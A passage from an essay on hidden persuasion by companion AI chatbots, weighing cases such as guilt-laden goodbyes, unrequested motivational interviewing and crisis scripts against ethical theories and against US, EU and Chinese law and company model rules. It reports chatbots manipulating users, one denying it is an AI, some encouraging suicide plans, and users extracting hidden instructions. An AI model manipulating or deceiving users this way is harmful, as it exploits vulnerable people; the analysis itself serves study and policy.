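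A therapist who abuses a client's trust can also lose the right to practise. Iftikhar and colleagues point out that a language model has no licence to lose and that the rules on professional liability don't cover it. Herbener and colleagues worry about a "responsibility gap", in which a chatbot harms someone in a way that neither its maker nor its operator foresaw or controlled. They want makers to state beforehand who will be responsible for harm. The gap seems fairly narrow for techniques that an operator has written into a prompt, because somebody intended the result, and wider for habits that a model picked up in training. Families have also sued, and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle five cases. Unlike the loss of a licence, though, a settlement allows the company to keep operating.

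An operator could meet most of these conditions by asking users whether they want this kind of help and what they want it for, employing clinicians to read transcripts, checking how users are doing, and naming someone who answers for mistakes. But in doing so, it would tell users most of what it had hoped to hide.

### The case for more latitude

A companion AI isn't a therapist, so its operator might say it shouldn't have to follow a therapist's rules. Friends constantly steer one another without announcing it. Miller and Rollnick (2013), in *Conversations about Change*, observe that people talk about change every day and that one of the main functions of language is to motivate others. Ruth doesn't have to explain her methods to Colin before she asks about his divorce, and it may seem unfair to require that of Robin.

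Ruth's silence is harmless partly because Colin knows her. He can guess what she wants, he influences her in return, and she earns nothing if he stays another hour. If she were paid for every minute she kept him talking, he would expect her to say so. Robin's operator can also test hundreds of versions of a sentence on thousands of people and keep the one that works best, which no friend can do. And Marta may be less guarded with Robin than with a friend. According to Herbener and colleagues, people may confide in software because they believe it can't judge them.

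In *Tool or Companion?*, Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) argue that treating chatbots as social beings is misleading, and that designs suggesting personality and warmth encourage people to do it. An operator that has worked hard to make Robin seem like a friend can't easily defend concealment by saying that friends needn't explain themselves. These objections don't rule out ordinary tact, however. Robin can put bad news gently, or let Marta finish complaining before it makes a suggestion, without having to announce either.

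Users of role-play can say that they have chosen a fiction. Someone who picks a possessive vampire wants him to be possessive, and disclosing the instruction behind his jealousy would ruin the scene. This is a good argument for what happens inside the story, but it doesn't extend to the user's sleep, money or medication. All five characters that Hengesbach and Winters tested said that the conversation was confidential, although the company's terms allow it to use and commercialise whatever people write. Unlike the secrets told to a psychiatrist in a novel, the secrets that users tell these characters are often real, and so is any Prozac they take. A user can also leave the story, as Carlos did when he told Ani that he was married, and from then on his earlier choice of a fiction doesn't excuse much.

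A therapist who uses reflective listening can describe it in a minute at the first session and answer questions later, and the operator of a companion AI can do the same. Therapists don't explain every sentence they say, and a companion AI needn't either. Constant explanation would spoil a conversation, and most of the people interviewed for DISARM disliked repeated interruptions, even when a chatbot was manipulating them.

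The most serious argument for concealment is that it may save a life. A person who has just mentioned suicide may stop talking if the chatbot announces that it is following its suicide procedure. Companion apps could also handle such conversations much better. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, had a language model play six suicidal people of different ages in 960 conversations with Character.AI, Replika and four general chatbots. Another model then flagged harmful behaviour, such as playing down the risk, endorsing harmful beliefs or drawing the person away from human contact. The companion apps averaged about 15 flags per 20-turn conversation, compared with 5 for the general chatbots. They did worst when the simulated user had moved from thinking about suicide to planning it, and at that stage some replies encouraged the plan.

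Grok 4.3, a general chatbot, averaged 12 flags, while GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4, so being a companion app doesn't fully explain the difference. The users were simulated, and although clinical and other experts checked the definitions of harmful behaviour, they didn't check the model's judgments of each conversation. Those limits make small differences unreliable, but they probably can't explain a gap this large. A good script would improve on what many companion users now get.

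The need for concealment is much narrower than an operator might claim. Robin should not interrupt a person in crisis to describe its instructions. But before any crisis, the operator can tell every user that Robin will respond in a particular way if they mention suicide. It can also say whether a human will find out. Users could reasonably assume that someone will, because therapists sometimes have a duty to warn others when a patient is in danger. Herbener and colleagues think more research is needed on how a chatbot could carry out that duty.

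### Five cases

The table applies four views to five things that a companion AI might do. The columns on hidden influence and carelessness show whether each behaviour counts as manipulation under those theories. Defenders of each theory accept that manipulation can sometimes be justified, so a "yes" in either column is a strong objection to the behaviour but doesn't settle whether it is acceptable.

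| Case | Consent: acceptable? | Hidden influence: manipulation? | Carelessness: manipulation? | Consequences: acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt at a goodbye | No | Yes, because of the hidden commercial aim | Yes | No |
| Reflective listening | Yes | No, if the aim is the one the user assumes | No, if it is there to help her think | Usually |
| Unrequested motivational interviewing about drinking | No | Yes | Depends on how the chatbot does it | Perhaps, but asking first is probably better |
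| Crisis script | Yes, preferably with notice beforehand | No, if the aim is clear | No, if it is there to help the user | Yes, if it works |
| Gradual pressure to see friends | Not unless the user wants it | Yes | Depends on the kind of pressure | Uncertain |

Marta says that she is going to bed, and Robin replies that it will be lonely without her. She has just said what she wants, so the operator can hardly claim that she consents to being kept up. The hidden-influence theory doesn't count an open guilt trip as manipulation, and Marta can see the guilt. But she would take the line as part of Robin's character, without seeing that the operator put it there to make her stay another fifteen minutes. On the carelessness view, the line gives her no real reason to stay, because Robin won't be lonely. The consequences are also poor, since such replies kept people talking in the farewell experiments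 with no sign that they enjoyed it more. If the operator announced the aim, the hidden-influence objection would disappear, but the objections about consent, carelessness and consequences would remain.

Marta writes that her sister forgot her birthday, and Robin uses reflective listening, answering, "It sounds as if you felt left out." All four views can accept this because she came to talk, she assumes Robin is supposed to understand what she tells it, and the reply may help her work out why she is upset. The verdict changes if the operator keeps the technique only because it lengthens sessions.

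The effect of reflective listening can also depend on what the chatbot reflects. Iftikhar and colleagues describe a simulated session in which a client felt that her father wished she had never been born. The chatbot repeated this back to her as a heavy burden, and all three psychologists thought this made things worse by reinforcing her belief. They also objected to phrases such as "I understand", which they called deceptive empathy. Condemning every such phrase seems too strict, since many users will read it as a figure of speech. Still, "I know just how that feels" is a false claim about Robin, unlike "you felt left out", which is a guess about Marta that she can correct.

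Most evenings, Gareth tells his companion chatbot about the wine he has opened. He has never asked for help with his drinking, but the operator has instructed the chatbot to use motivational interviewing whenever a user seems to drink heavily. It asks him to say more when he mentions that he slept badly, and changes the subject when he mentions how good the wine was.

This selectiveness is part of the method. According to Miller and Rollnick, the counsellor deliberately draws out a client's arguments for change and avoids drawing out the arguments against. They deny that the method is a trick, because it can't create a motivation that the client doesn't have, and they contrast it with the popular image of paradoxical intention as a way of outwitting people. Black and Forsberg (2020), in *Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care*, find this too optimistic.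 They think that reinforcing almost any remark in favour of change may alter what a client does, whether or not the remark reflects his deeper values, and that playing down good reasons against change can distort his decision. They also don't think a counsellor's compassion is enough of a safeguard, since a well-meaning counsellor can be wrong about what is good for the client.

Gareth hasn't agreed to counselling and thinks he is just chatting, so the chatbot's use of the technique is objectionable on the first two views. On the carelessness view, it matters whether the chatbot helps him notice reasons he really has or seizes on any remark that might get him to drink less. A consequentialist could cite good evidence that motivational interviewing works. But much of that evidence comes from counsellors who used it in treatment, and a chatbot that misjudges Gareth could make him less willing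 to talk about his drinking.

The chatbot could instead say to Gareth, "You've mentioned the wine a few times. Is that something you'd like to talk about?" If he agrees, nearly every objection goes away. If he isn't sure, it could discuss the advantages and disadvantages of drinking with him, giving both equal attention, as Miller and Rollnick suggest when a counsellor doesn't want to influence the choice. A consequentialist would have a reason to prefer the hidden version only if the question made Gareth less likely to cut down. Miller (1994), in *Motivational interviewing*, notes that ethical concerns arise when the therapist's strategy doesn't seem to match how ready the person is to change. A chatbot can hardly tell how ready Gareth is without asking him something.

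A user named Nadia writes that she has been thinking about ending her life. The chatbot asks directly whether she is in immediate danger, takes her answer seriously, gives her a helpline number and encourages her to contact someone she trusts. She doesn't know that the operator wrote these steps in advance, but she can see what the chatbot is trying to do. Most people would probably agree to this response if the operator described it beforehand, and a consequentialist will approve if it helps.

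The carelessness view is a useful warning here, because an operator can also write a script to protect itself. Iftikhar and colleagues describe a chatbot that told a lonely, depressed client it was "unable to provide the help that you need". The chatbot suggested talking to a professional or a trusted person but gave no helpline or other contact. One psychologist thought a client who already felt rejected would experience this as another rejection.

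The four views disagree again if Nadia tries to end the conversation and the chatbot answers, "Please don't go, I need you," much the same line Robin used on Marta. A consequentialist might accept it if it kept Nadia talking until help arrived. Someone who cares most about consent might also accept it, reasoning that Nadia would have agreed to it on a better day, but the operator has never met her and would be guessing. "I'd like to keep talking until you've reached someone" would serve nearly the same purpose without the false plea or making her responsible for the chatbot's feelings.

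Walter, a widower, talks to his companion AI for four hours a day and sees nobody. The operator has instructed it to mention his old friends a little more often each week and to be slightly duller on days when he stays in. Many clinicians would share the aim of getting him to see people. Liao and colleagues count encouraging human contact as protective and displacing it as harmful.

The changes are a clear case of hidden influence, because Walter hasn't agreed to them and they are kept small so that he won't notice. On the carelessness view, the two methods differ. A reminder of how much he enjoyed playing cards with a friend shows him a reason to call the friend, while duller replies only make the evening at home worse, without telling him anything about his friends.

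A consequentialist would want to know why Walter sees nobody. He may be shy and grateful for a push. He may also have quarrelled with his friends or be too ill to go out, in which case the operator would be taking away some of his only company for no benefit. A safer approach would be for the chatbot to ask whether he would like some encouragement to contact people. If he says yes, all four views can accept the reminders. If he says no, only a consequentialist could still defend secretly pressuring him, and would need evidence that people like Walter end up better off.

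## What do laws and company rules already require?

If Walter lives in California, the state's law on companion chatbots doesn't stop the chatbot's operator from secretly pressuring him to see his friends. The operator must tell him that the chatbot isn't human, if he might otherwise think it is, and must have a plan for handling talk of suicide. Other laws might help him, but American lawmakers have written their companion rules mostly to protect children. Of the five things an operator can hide, those rules consistently require it to reveal only that the user is talking to an AI. They rarely give users a right to know the method, its aim, what the system has inferred about them, or who benefits.

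### Twelve state laws

Twelve states had passed companion-chatbot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require operators to tell users they are talking to an AI, and to have a procedure for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to help. Ten also protect minors, generally with measures against emotional dependence and against manipulative ways of prolonging use, such as awarding points, as Ani reportedly did. The exceptions were Rhode Island and New York, which has since passed a second law.

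Washington requires operators to prevent their chatbots from claiming to be human to anyone, while several other states require this only with minors. Connecticut doesn't allow an operator to offer minors a companion if the operator could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions.

California's chatbot law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), has no rule about manipulation. Yet a summary for legislators, the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), describes its purpose as addressing "emotional manipulation risks", particularly in how chatbots respond to talk of suicide. Under the law, operators must tell an adult like Marta that she is talking to an AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human, so the grey label under Robin's picture is probably enough. Operators must always tell users they know to be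 minors that they are talking to an AI, and must remind them of this and suggest a break at least every three hours.

The law requires operators to disclose something like a method in one case. They must publish details on their websites of how they prevent content about suicide and self-harm, including how they refer users to a crisis service. This is roughly the advance notice that a chatbot's crisis script needs, although few users in crisis will have read it. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made.

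Someone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 or their actual damages, whichever is greater. But Marta could not sue under this law over the rule that kept her talking for fifteen minutes, because the rule doesn't violate it.

### Adam's Law

California's second companion law, SB 1119, goes much further for children. The governor signed it on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. His parents have sued OpenAI, which disputes liability (Brinsa, 2026, *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable*).

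From then on, an operator must complete a written risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the assessment must cover foreseeable physical and financial harm to children, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The operator must explain how it evaluated these harms and take reasonable measures against the risks it finds. It doesn't have to publish the assessment, and parents and children see only a "high-level description" of the safeguards. Larger operators will also need independent audits.

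The law also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from discouraging a child from taking breaks, suggesting that the child needs to come back often, or presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. The same requirement covers excessive praise, romantic interest, and encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. It also covers attempts to treat the child's mental health, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device. Push notifications and memory of earlier conversations must be off by default, and only a parent can turn them on. Sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds can have memory if the operator has suitable safeguards.

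These rules limit what the chatbot does, and an operator can't get around them by disclosing the technique. Adam's Law also requires some disclosure. Operators must repeatedly notify children that they are talking to an AI, and must label advertisements. If a child's account is linked to a parent's, operators must tell the child in advance that the parent may receive an alert if the chatbot detects a risk. That gives the child some warning that the system is drawing conclusions about her. She would not learn that it had rated her as lonely and changed its manner in response. The advertising label would not cover a question the chatbot asked in order to sell a subscription.

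Adults may benefit from the protections for children, because an operator that doesn't determine its users' ages must give all of them most of those protections. If Robin's operator chose not to determine ages, it would have to take reasonable measures to stop Robin from discouraging Marta's breaks, even though she is an adult.

Adam's Law removes SB 243's special duties toward known minors, including the reminders every three hours, but its replacements don't start until July 2027. Californian laws normally take effect on 1 January, so for six months the companion laws may not require operators to remind children to take breaks.

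### New York's twelve unsafe features

New York's first AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to the Business Council of New York State's memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, which urged legislators to give that law time to work before adding another. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026, according to Brinsa's (2026) *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

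The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that an operator may offer only after using an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor. Asking users whether they are adults isn't enough. The features include implying a personal relationship, making emotional appeals, flattering the user and encouraging secrecy. A chatbot also may not raise a young user's emotions beyond a direct response to what she wrote, or use personal information from more than twelve hours ago or from any previous session.

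Suppose a sixteen-year-old in New York had written Marta's message. Robin's reply would almost certainly break the rule on personal information, because it mentions something she said the week before about the woman at pottery. It might also break the rule on unsolicited emotional content. The law makes no exception if the operator explains the technique to her, or even if it gets her to ask for it. But once the operator has checked that Marta is an adult, this law lets it use the same technique on her without explaining it.

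Treating minors differently makes some sense, because disclosure protects people only if they understand it and can act on it, and a sixteen-year-old attached to Robin may do neither. But bans can also block helpful techniques. The Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group that Brinsa cites, gives the example of a child who mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar containing peanuts. The chatbot might not be allowed to use the earlier message to warn the child. The group also asks whether "I'm proud of you for telling me that" is encouragement or forbidden flattery.

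*New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that an earlier draft of the law covered only flattery that took priority over the user's safety, a limit the final text dropped. The rule on engagement is narrower. It covers outputs that pursue engagement at the expense of the chatbot's safety guardrails, so an instruction to keep a teenager talking for fifteen minutes would not obviously break it. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, considers the law deeply flawed and says its vagueness raises free-speech concerns.

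### Europe's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques, whether they are used on adults or children. It has applied since 2 February 2025. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban applies only when four conditions are all met.

First, a company must put an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. Robin's operator plainly does.

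Second, the system must use a subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive technique. Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, such as an image shown too briefly to notice. Manipulative techniques aim to influence behaviour in ways that undermine autonomy, often by exploiting a bias or weakness. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The manipulation doesn't have to be intended, despite the word "purposefully". The Commission includes systems that learn such techniques from training data or human feedback, unless the behaviour is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions. An operator can't excuse a manipulative farewell just by saying that the model learned it in training.

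Third, the technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour. It has to appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, so that they do something they would not otherwise have done.

Fourth, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether small effects add up. Brief, reversible harm may not count as significant unless it happens often.

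Robin's fifteen-minute rule could well meet the second condition, since it uses Marta's loneliness for a purpose she doesn't know about. It might meet the third if she would otherwise have gone to bed. But twenty more minutes of conversation and a better mood are not significant harm. The operator would face a greater legal risk if Robin did this every night to many thousands of people and some of them lost sleep or stopped seeing their friends. A regulator would then have to show a plausible link between the technique and the harm.

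The Commission gives two examples of companion apps. The first, which illustrates the psychological harm that the ban is meant to prevent, uses human-like features and emotional cues to make people dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may lead to suicidal behaviour or violence. The second, which is allowed, has a human-like design that makes it more appealing and its users more engaged, but does nothing else manipulative that is likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. Most commercial companions probably fall between the two, and the Commission's guidelines give no way to measure when engagement becomes unhealthy dependence.

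A second ban covers the exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Commission says loneliness is not such a situation, because anyone may experience it. Exploiting loneliness can still fall under the first ban, however.

Concealed techniques that help the user are mostly allowed. The Commission describes a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking, and places it outside the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. By the same reasoning, Gareth's operator could probably use motivational interviewing on him without asking and not violate this ban. The rule is stricter for clinicians, who the Commission says may use subliminal techniques in psychological treatment when they follow the law and medical standards, which includes getting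 the patient's explicit consent. So an app that helps people quit smoking may need less permission than a psychologist who uses the same technique.

Disclosure matters less directly under the ban, because the Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion partly by whether people know about the influence and can choose it freely. For example, the Commission does not consider a language-learning system manipulative if the system uses subliminal techniques openly and with the learner's consent. The Commission encourages operators to explain how their systems work, but the ban doesn't require them to. Disclosure is also not a complete defence, because the ban can cover techniques that people know about but can't resist.

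The guidelines are not binding, according to the *Prohibited practices* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, and authorities must judge each case on its facts. The Commission wants the ban read narrowly because the fines are so high.

### What Europeans must be told

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to make sure that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's (2026) communication on its guidelines. In the guidelines themselves, the European Commission (2026) says that the notice should help people decide how far to trust the system, and warns that giving it doesn't make a system lawful in other respects.

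According to the law firm Covington, the same article includes a duty to tell people when an emotion recognition system is operating on them. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A companion that detected sadness in Marta's voice would therefore have to tell her. This rule doesn't apply to Robin, which inferred her loneliness from what she typed.

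European data-protection law fills part of the gap, since a rating that Marta is probably lonely is personal data about her. She can ask for a copy, and the operator must tell her the purposes for which it uses her data. But she would have to think to ask, and a privacy policy can state a purpose in very general terms. Italy's regulator used this law to fine the companion app Replika €5 million, partly over inadequate age checks (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*).

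Consumer law may fit the fifteen-minute rule better. Under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, hiding the commercial intent of a practice is misleading if the intent isn't apparent from the context and hiding it is likely to affect a consumer's decision. In its 2021 guidance, the Commission counted continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed, as such a decision. Staying in a conversation seems similar. Marta's operator could argue that everyone knows a free trial is meant to sell a subscription, but a question about a pottery class doesn't look like part of the sale. Of these laws, the directive comes closest to a general duty to reveal who benefits, and it doesn't require significant harm. The Commission planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act in the last quarter of 2026, and the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act* page lists addictive design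 among the problems that prompted it.

### The Federal Trade Commission and China

The United States has no federal law like the EU's ban. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and leaving out information that would matter to a reasonable consumer can be deceptive. In principle, this authority could cover a hidden instruction to keep trial users talking.

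In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test their companion chatbots and make money from engagement. The FTC was conducting a study and didn't accuse any of them of breaking the law. A year later it confirmed a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. In October, Washenko's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (2026) reported that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. But the news reports summarised in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) don't identify the conduct under investigation, so the investigation may have little to do with companionship.

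The FTC has also proposed a policy statement warning that companies may deceive consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with certain state laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The agency asked for comments on it in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). By the same reasoning, secretly steering a conversation to sell a subscription can presumably deceive consumers too, but the FTC has not drawn that conclusion.

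In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft would require providers to make clear that the user is talking to an AI and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. It would bar them from setting emotional traps to induce unreasonable decisions, and from designing a service to replace human contact or cause addiction. A final version could be stricter or looser.

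One clause of the draft would require providers of emotional companionship to offer an easy way out and forbid them from obstructing a user who wants to leave. A character who says "You're leaving already?" may or may not be obstructing the user, but one who grabs the user's arm would be harder to defend. Providers would also have to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and step in when they find either to be extreme. An operator in China might therefore have to infer the kind of thing about Marta that a European might want the right to see.

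### Who can enforce these laws

| Rule | Whom it protects | What users must learn | Who can act | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | All users | That it is an AI, if they might be misled or the operator knows they are minors; the suicide protocol | Injured users | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if greater |
| Adam's Law | Children, and everyone if the operator doesn't determine ages | That it is an AI; which messages are advertising; that a linked parent may be alerted | Public prosecutors; harmed children or their parents | Up to $15,000 per child for each intentional violation; damages |
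| New York's S9051B | Minors, and adults until the operator checks their age | Nothing about the technique, since the law restricts features | The attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation; repayment of profits |
| EU ban on manipulation | Everyone | Nothing specific | National market surveillance authorities | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU transparency rules | Everyone | That it is an AI, unless obvious; biometric emotion recognition | National market surveillance authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

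Marta can complain to an authority about a suspected breach of the EU ban without proving that it harmed her. But she would first have to suspect something, and she has little reason to if the hidden technique works. Under Adam's Law, a child who sues for emotional harm must show serious distress, so prosecutors are more likely than families to bring cases over everyday techniques that keep children talking.

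### What AI companies ask of their models

Some companies' written rules go further than the law. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants Claude to think and behave. It tells Claude not to use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's reasoning, and to appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It also says that "something has likely gone wrong" if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing.

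This resembles the publicity test and has the same weakness, because Claude can be comfortable disclosing a method without ever mentioning it. The constitution also lets operators give Claude another name and personality and keep their instructions confidential. But Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, and operators may not use it to manipulate users against their own interests.

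A version of Robin built on Claude could therefore use reflective listening without disclosing it. It should refuse to make Marta feel guilty about going to bed. The fifteen-minute rule is harder to judge, because an instruction to keep users talking doesn't look harmful, and Claude might not be told about the subscriptions. But the constitution says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about us is, which counts against following the rule when Marta wants to sleep.

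OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, tells the assistant never to steer users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own", including through psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. That rule alone doesn't clearly cover the wish to sell Marta a subscription, which is the operator's agenda. A section added in October 2025 is more relevant to companions, because it tells the assistant to support people's ties to the wider world and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself. For its own consumer products, OpenAI also promises transparency about the important rules behind the models' behaviour, which comes closer to disclosing a method than most of the laws do. The promise doesn't extend to other companies that build on its models, and they can keep their instructions private.

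These documents apply only to the companies' own models. They would not have applied to Ani, whose exposed prompt included instructions for jealousy and codependence, or to a companion app running on another developer's model. Users also normally can't sue over a model's breach of its maker's published principles. The maker can retrain the model, cut off an operator that breaks its terms of use, or rewrite the principles.

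A company that publishes a rule takes on some legal risk. If it told the public that its chatbot never manipulates people and then secretly instructed it to, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. The FTC would have a harder time making a case against a company that had promised nothing.

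## What should a companion AI disclose, and when?

Most of the laws would require Robin's operator to tell Marta only that Robin is an AI, which she already knew. If the operator also wanted to tell her about its methods, it could use a notice at sign-up, a public list, answers to her questions, or notices during the conversation. It could combine all four, since each one misses some users who need the information.

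### What another AI label would add

Reminding users that they are talking to an AI does little to address the problem. Nearly all of them already know, and Michal Luria told Karpas that knowing "doesn't change how our brain works in response".

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo think that constant reminders that a chatbot isn't human could do harm. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, a summary of their opinion paper, people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them. Confiding makes people feel closer, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment that lawmakers hope to weaken. It could also make an isolated person feel more alone. The Milwaukee radio station WUWM reports a further worry that people may more readily reveal intimate things without the legal protection they would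 have with a doctor or lawyer. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo say that the effects of reminders need more research, so for now these concerns justify timing reminders carefully but not abolishing them.

### A notice at sign-up

Before her first conversation, Marta could read what methods Robin uses, what they are for and how the company makes money. This is a good time to tell her because she isn't attached to Robin yet and can easily choose another app. But she would be reading a general description of things that might not happen for weeks. The company would have to write a few sentences and might lose a few customers.

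An operator can technically comply without informing users, either by writing a sentence vague enough to cover anything or by putting a precise one where users are unlikely to see it. Even a prominent notice may fail, because people often ignore notices, as they did with DISARM's side panel. An operator can test its notice by asking some new users, a week later, what Robin does when they seem lonely, and should count the notice as a failure if most of them don't know.

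An operator can also use a notice as an excuse. When Marta complains that Robin keeps her up at night, the operator can reply that she agreed to it, which leaves her responsible for resisting. Knowing about an influence doesn't always help people resist it. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which disclosure sometimes led people to give biased advice too much weight or to feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

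Removing a harmful technique is better than warning people about it. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) proposes letting users remove a chatbot's social and emotional layers, and keeping guilt and simulated distress out of its default replies to a goodbye, according to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots*. Marta would then have less to defend herself against, but she would still need to be told about the remaining techniques.

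### A public list of techniques and aims

A public list would let Marta look up each of Robin's methods, along with its trigger and purpose. She would probably never read it, but journalists, psychologists and rival companies would, and she would benefit if one of them objected to the fifteen-minute rule. The operator would have to keep the list up to date, and competitors could copy the methods. Some users might also learn to avoid the phrases that trigger a crisis response, so the list should describe the response without giving the phrases.

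Published system prompts are only a partial model for disclosure, because they can omit text that shapes an AI's behavior. In 2025, Willison had to rely on a leak to read the instructions for Claude's tools, which Anthropic had left out of the prompts it publishes. Later that year, a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values, which Anthropic had used in training rather than in the system prompt. An Anthropic employee confirmed it was genuine, and the company later published it in full as Claude's constitution. The constitution is more than ten times as long as that model's published prompt.

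Readers can't tell what a prompt's instructions will do, even if they see the whole prompt. After Grok's antisemitic remarks, xAI ran experiments to find out which lines of its prompt had caused them. One was an instruction to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging". xAI wrote that line and still needed experiments to discover its effect, so an outsider could hardly have predicted it.

A useful list would therefore include how the operator judges each technique. For example, an entry might read, "Robin ends messages with a question, to help you talk. We judge this by session length." Users would learn more from the second sentence than from the first. An operator could comply in form only by listing eighty techniques, starting with "a friendly tone", and putting the fifteen-minute rule at number 63. It could also publish its standard prompt but leave out the notes its software adds about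 each user, such as Marta's loneliness rating and the date her trial ends.

### Truthful answers when a user asks

*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) studied what happens when people find out how a companion has been steering them. For about a month, 22 adults chatted with Day, a companion the researchers had built. Day followed one of two hidden strategies, digging persistently into a subject or getting "bored" and changing it. Most participants experienced both. In interviews afterwards, the researchers showed each person the psychological profile Day had worked from, its advice on how to talk to them, its stored memories and its goals for the next conversation.

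Half of the participants had at times felt that Day had its own agenda before the reveal, but the reveal still changed how all 22 saw their earlier conversations. One woman decided that Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation", though she thought that seeing its plan would have helped her keep up. One man preferred not to know because he would constantly be looking for hooks. Another participant said that nobody needs to understand a vacuum cleaner to use one. Twelve wanted to be able to set limits for Day, such as not digging so deep when they were tired.

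Yun and colleagues recommend "transparency-on-demand", in which users can find out what a companion is doing whenever they choose. Their participants were mostly young and were recruited through personal networks, so the proportions may not hold for other users. But the range of reactions is a good reason to let people decide how much they hear. This approach also doesn't interrupt anyone who would rather just chat.

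The main weakness of answering truthfully when asked is that people have to suspect something before they ask. It therefore protects them least from tactics they rarely notice, such as a farewell that plays on their curiosity. A permanent button marked "Why did Robin say that?" would help a little, because Marta could press it without suspecting anything.

Day itself did badly at answering truthfully. Its prompt told it to present itself as human, and when one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, it denied being an AI and asked whether she was feeling okay. Participants knew from the consent form that they would be talking to an AI, but some still minded when it lied about being one. Five objected to its claims about physical actions, such as having just made coffee, and one said that he would distrust an AI that pretended to be a person.

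Robin could technically comply, without disclosing anything, by answering every question with "I'm here to support you." For Robin to disclose more, the operator would have to drop its order never to mention the instructions. It would also have to put the public list in Robin's prompt, because a model can repeat what is in its prompt but may be unable to report which habits its training rewarded.

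### Notices in the conversation

If a notice appeared in the conversation, Marta would learn that Robin was using a technique on her in time to do something about it. DISARM's tags worked this way, but they also somewhat reduced people's trust in AI assistants generally, and that distrust would extend to honest companions. Neutral wording might reduce trust less than a warning about manipulation. An operator could technically comply by labelling almost every message "wellbeing support" until users stopped noticing the label.

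These notices are most useful for influence that the user hasn't asked for and might refuse, especially if it makes money for the operator. Marta doesn't need a notice each time Robin names a feeling. But if Robin is trying to keep her talking because her trial ends on Tuesday, she needs to know before she replies.

Disclosure can do harm in a crisis. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that reminding a desperate person that her companion isn't human could, in extreme cases, contribute to suicidal thoughts. They want researchers to find out when chatbots should pause these reminders. Explaining the crisis procedure to Nadia, the user who was thinking about ending her life, could be just as badly timed.

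Athabasca University's *Principle H* quotes a 1982 American Psychological Association principle under which a researcher who delays or withholds an explanation for humane reasons has a special responsibility to watch for damaging consequences. An operator that had described its crisis procedure at sign-up could follow the same rule by checking on Nadia afterwards. Once she was safe, it could tell her what the chatbot had done and whether a person had read her messages.

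### An eighty-word notice

An operator whose companion encouraged people to see their friends might show them this at sign-up:

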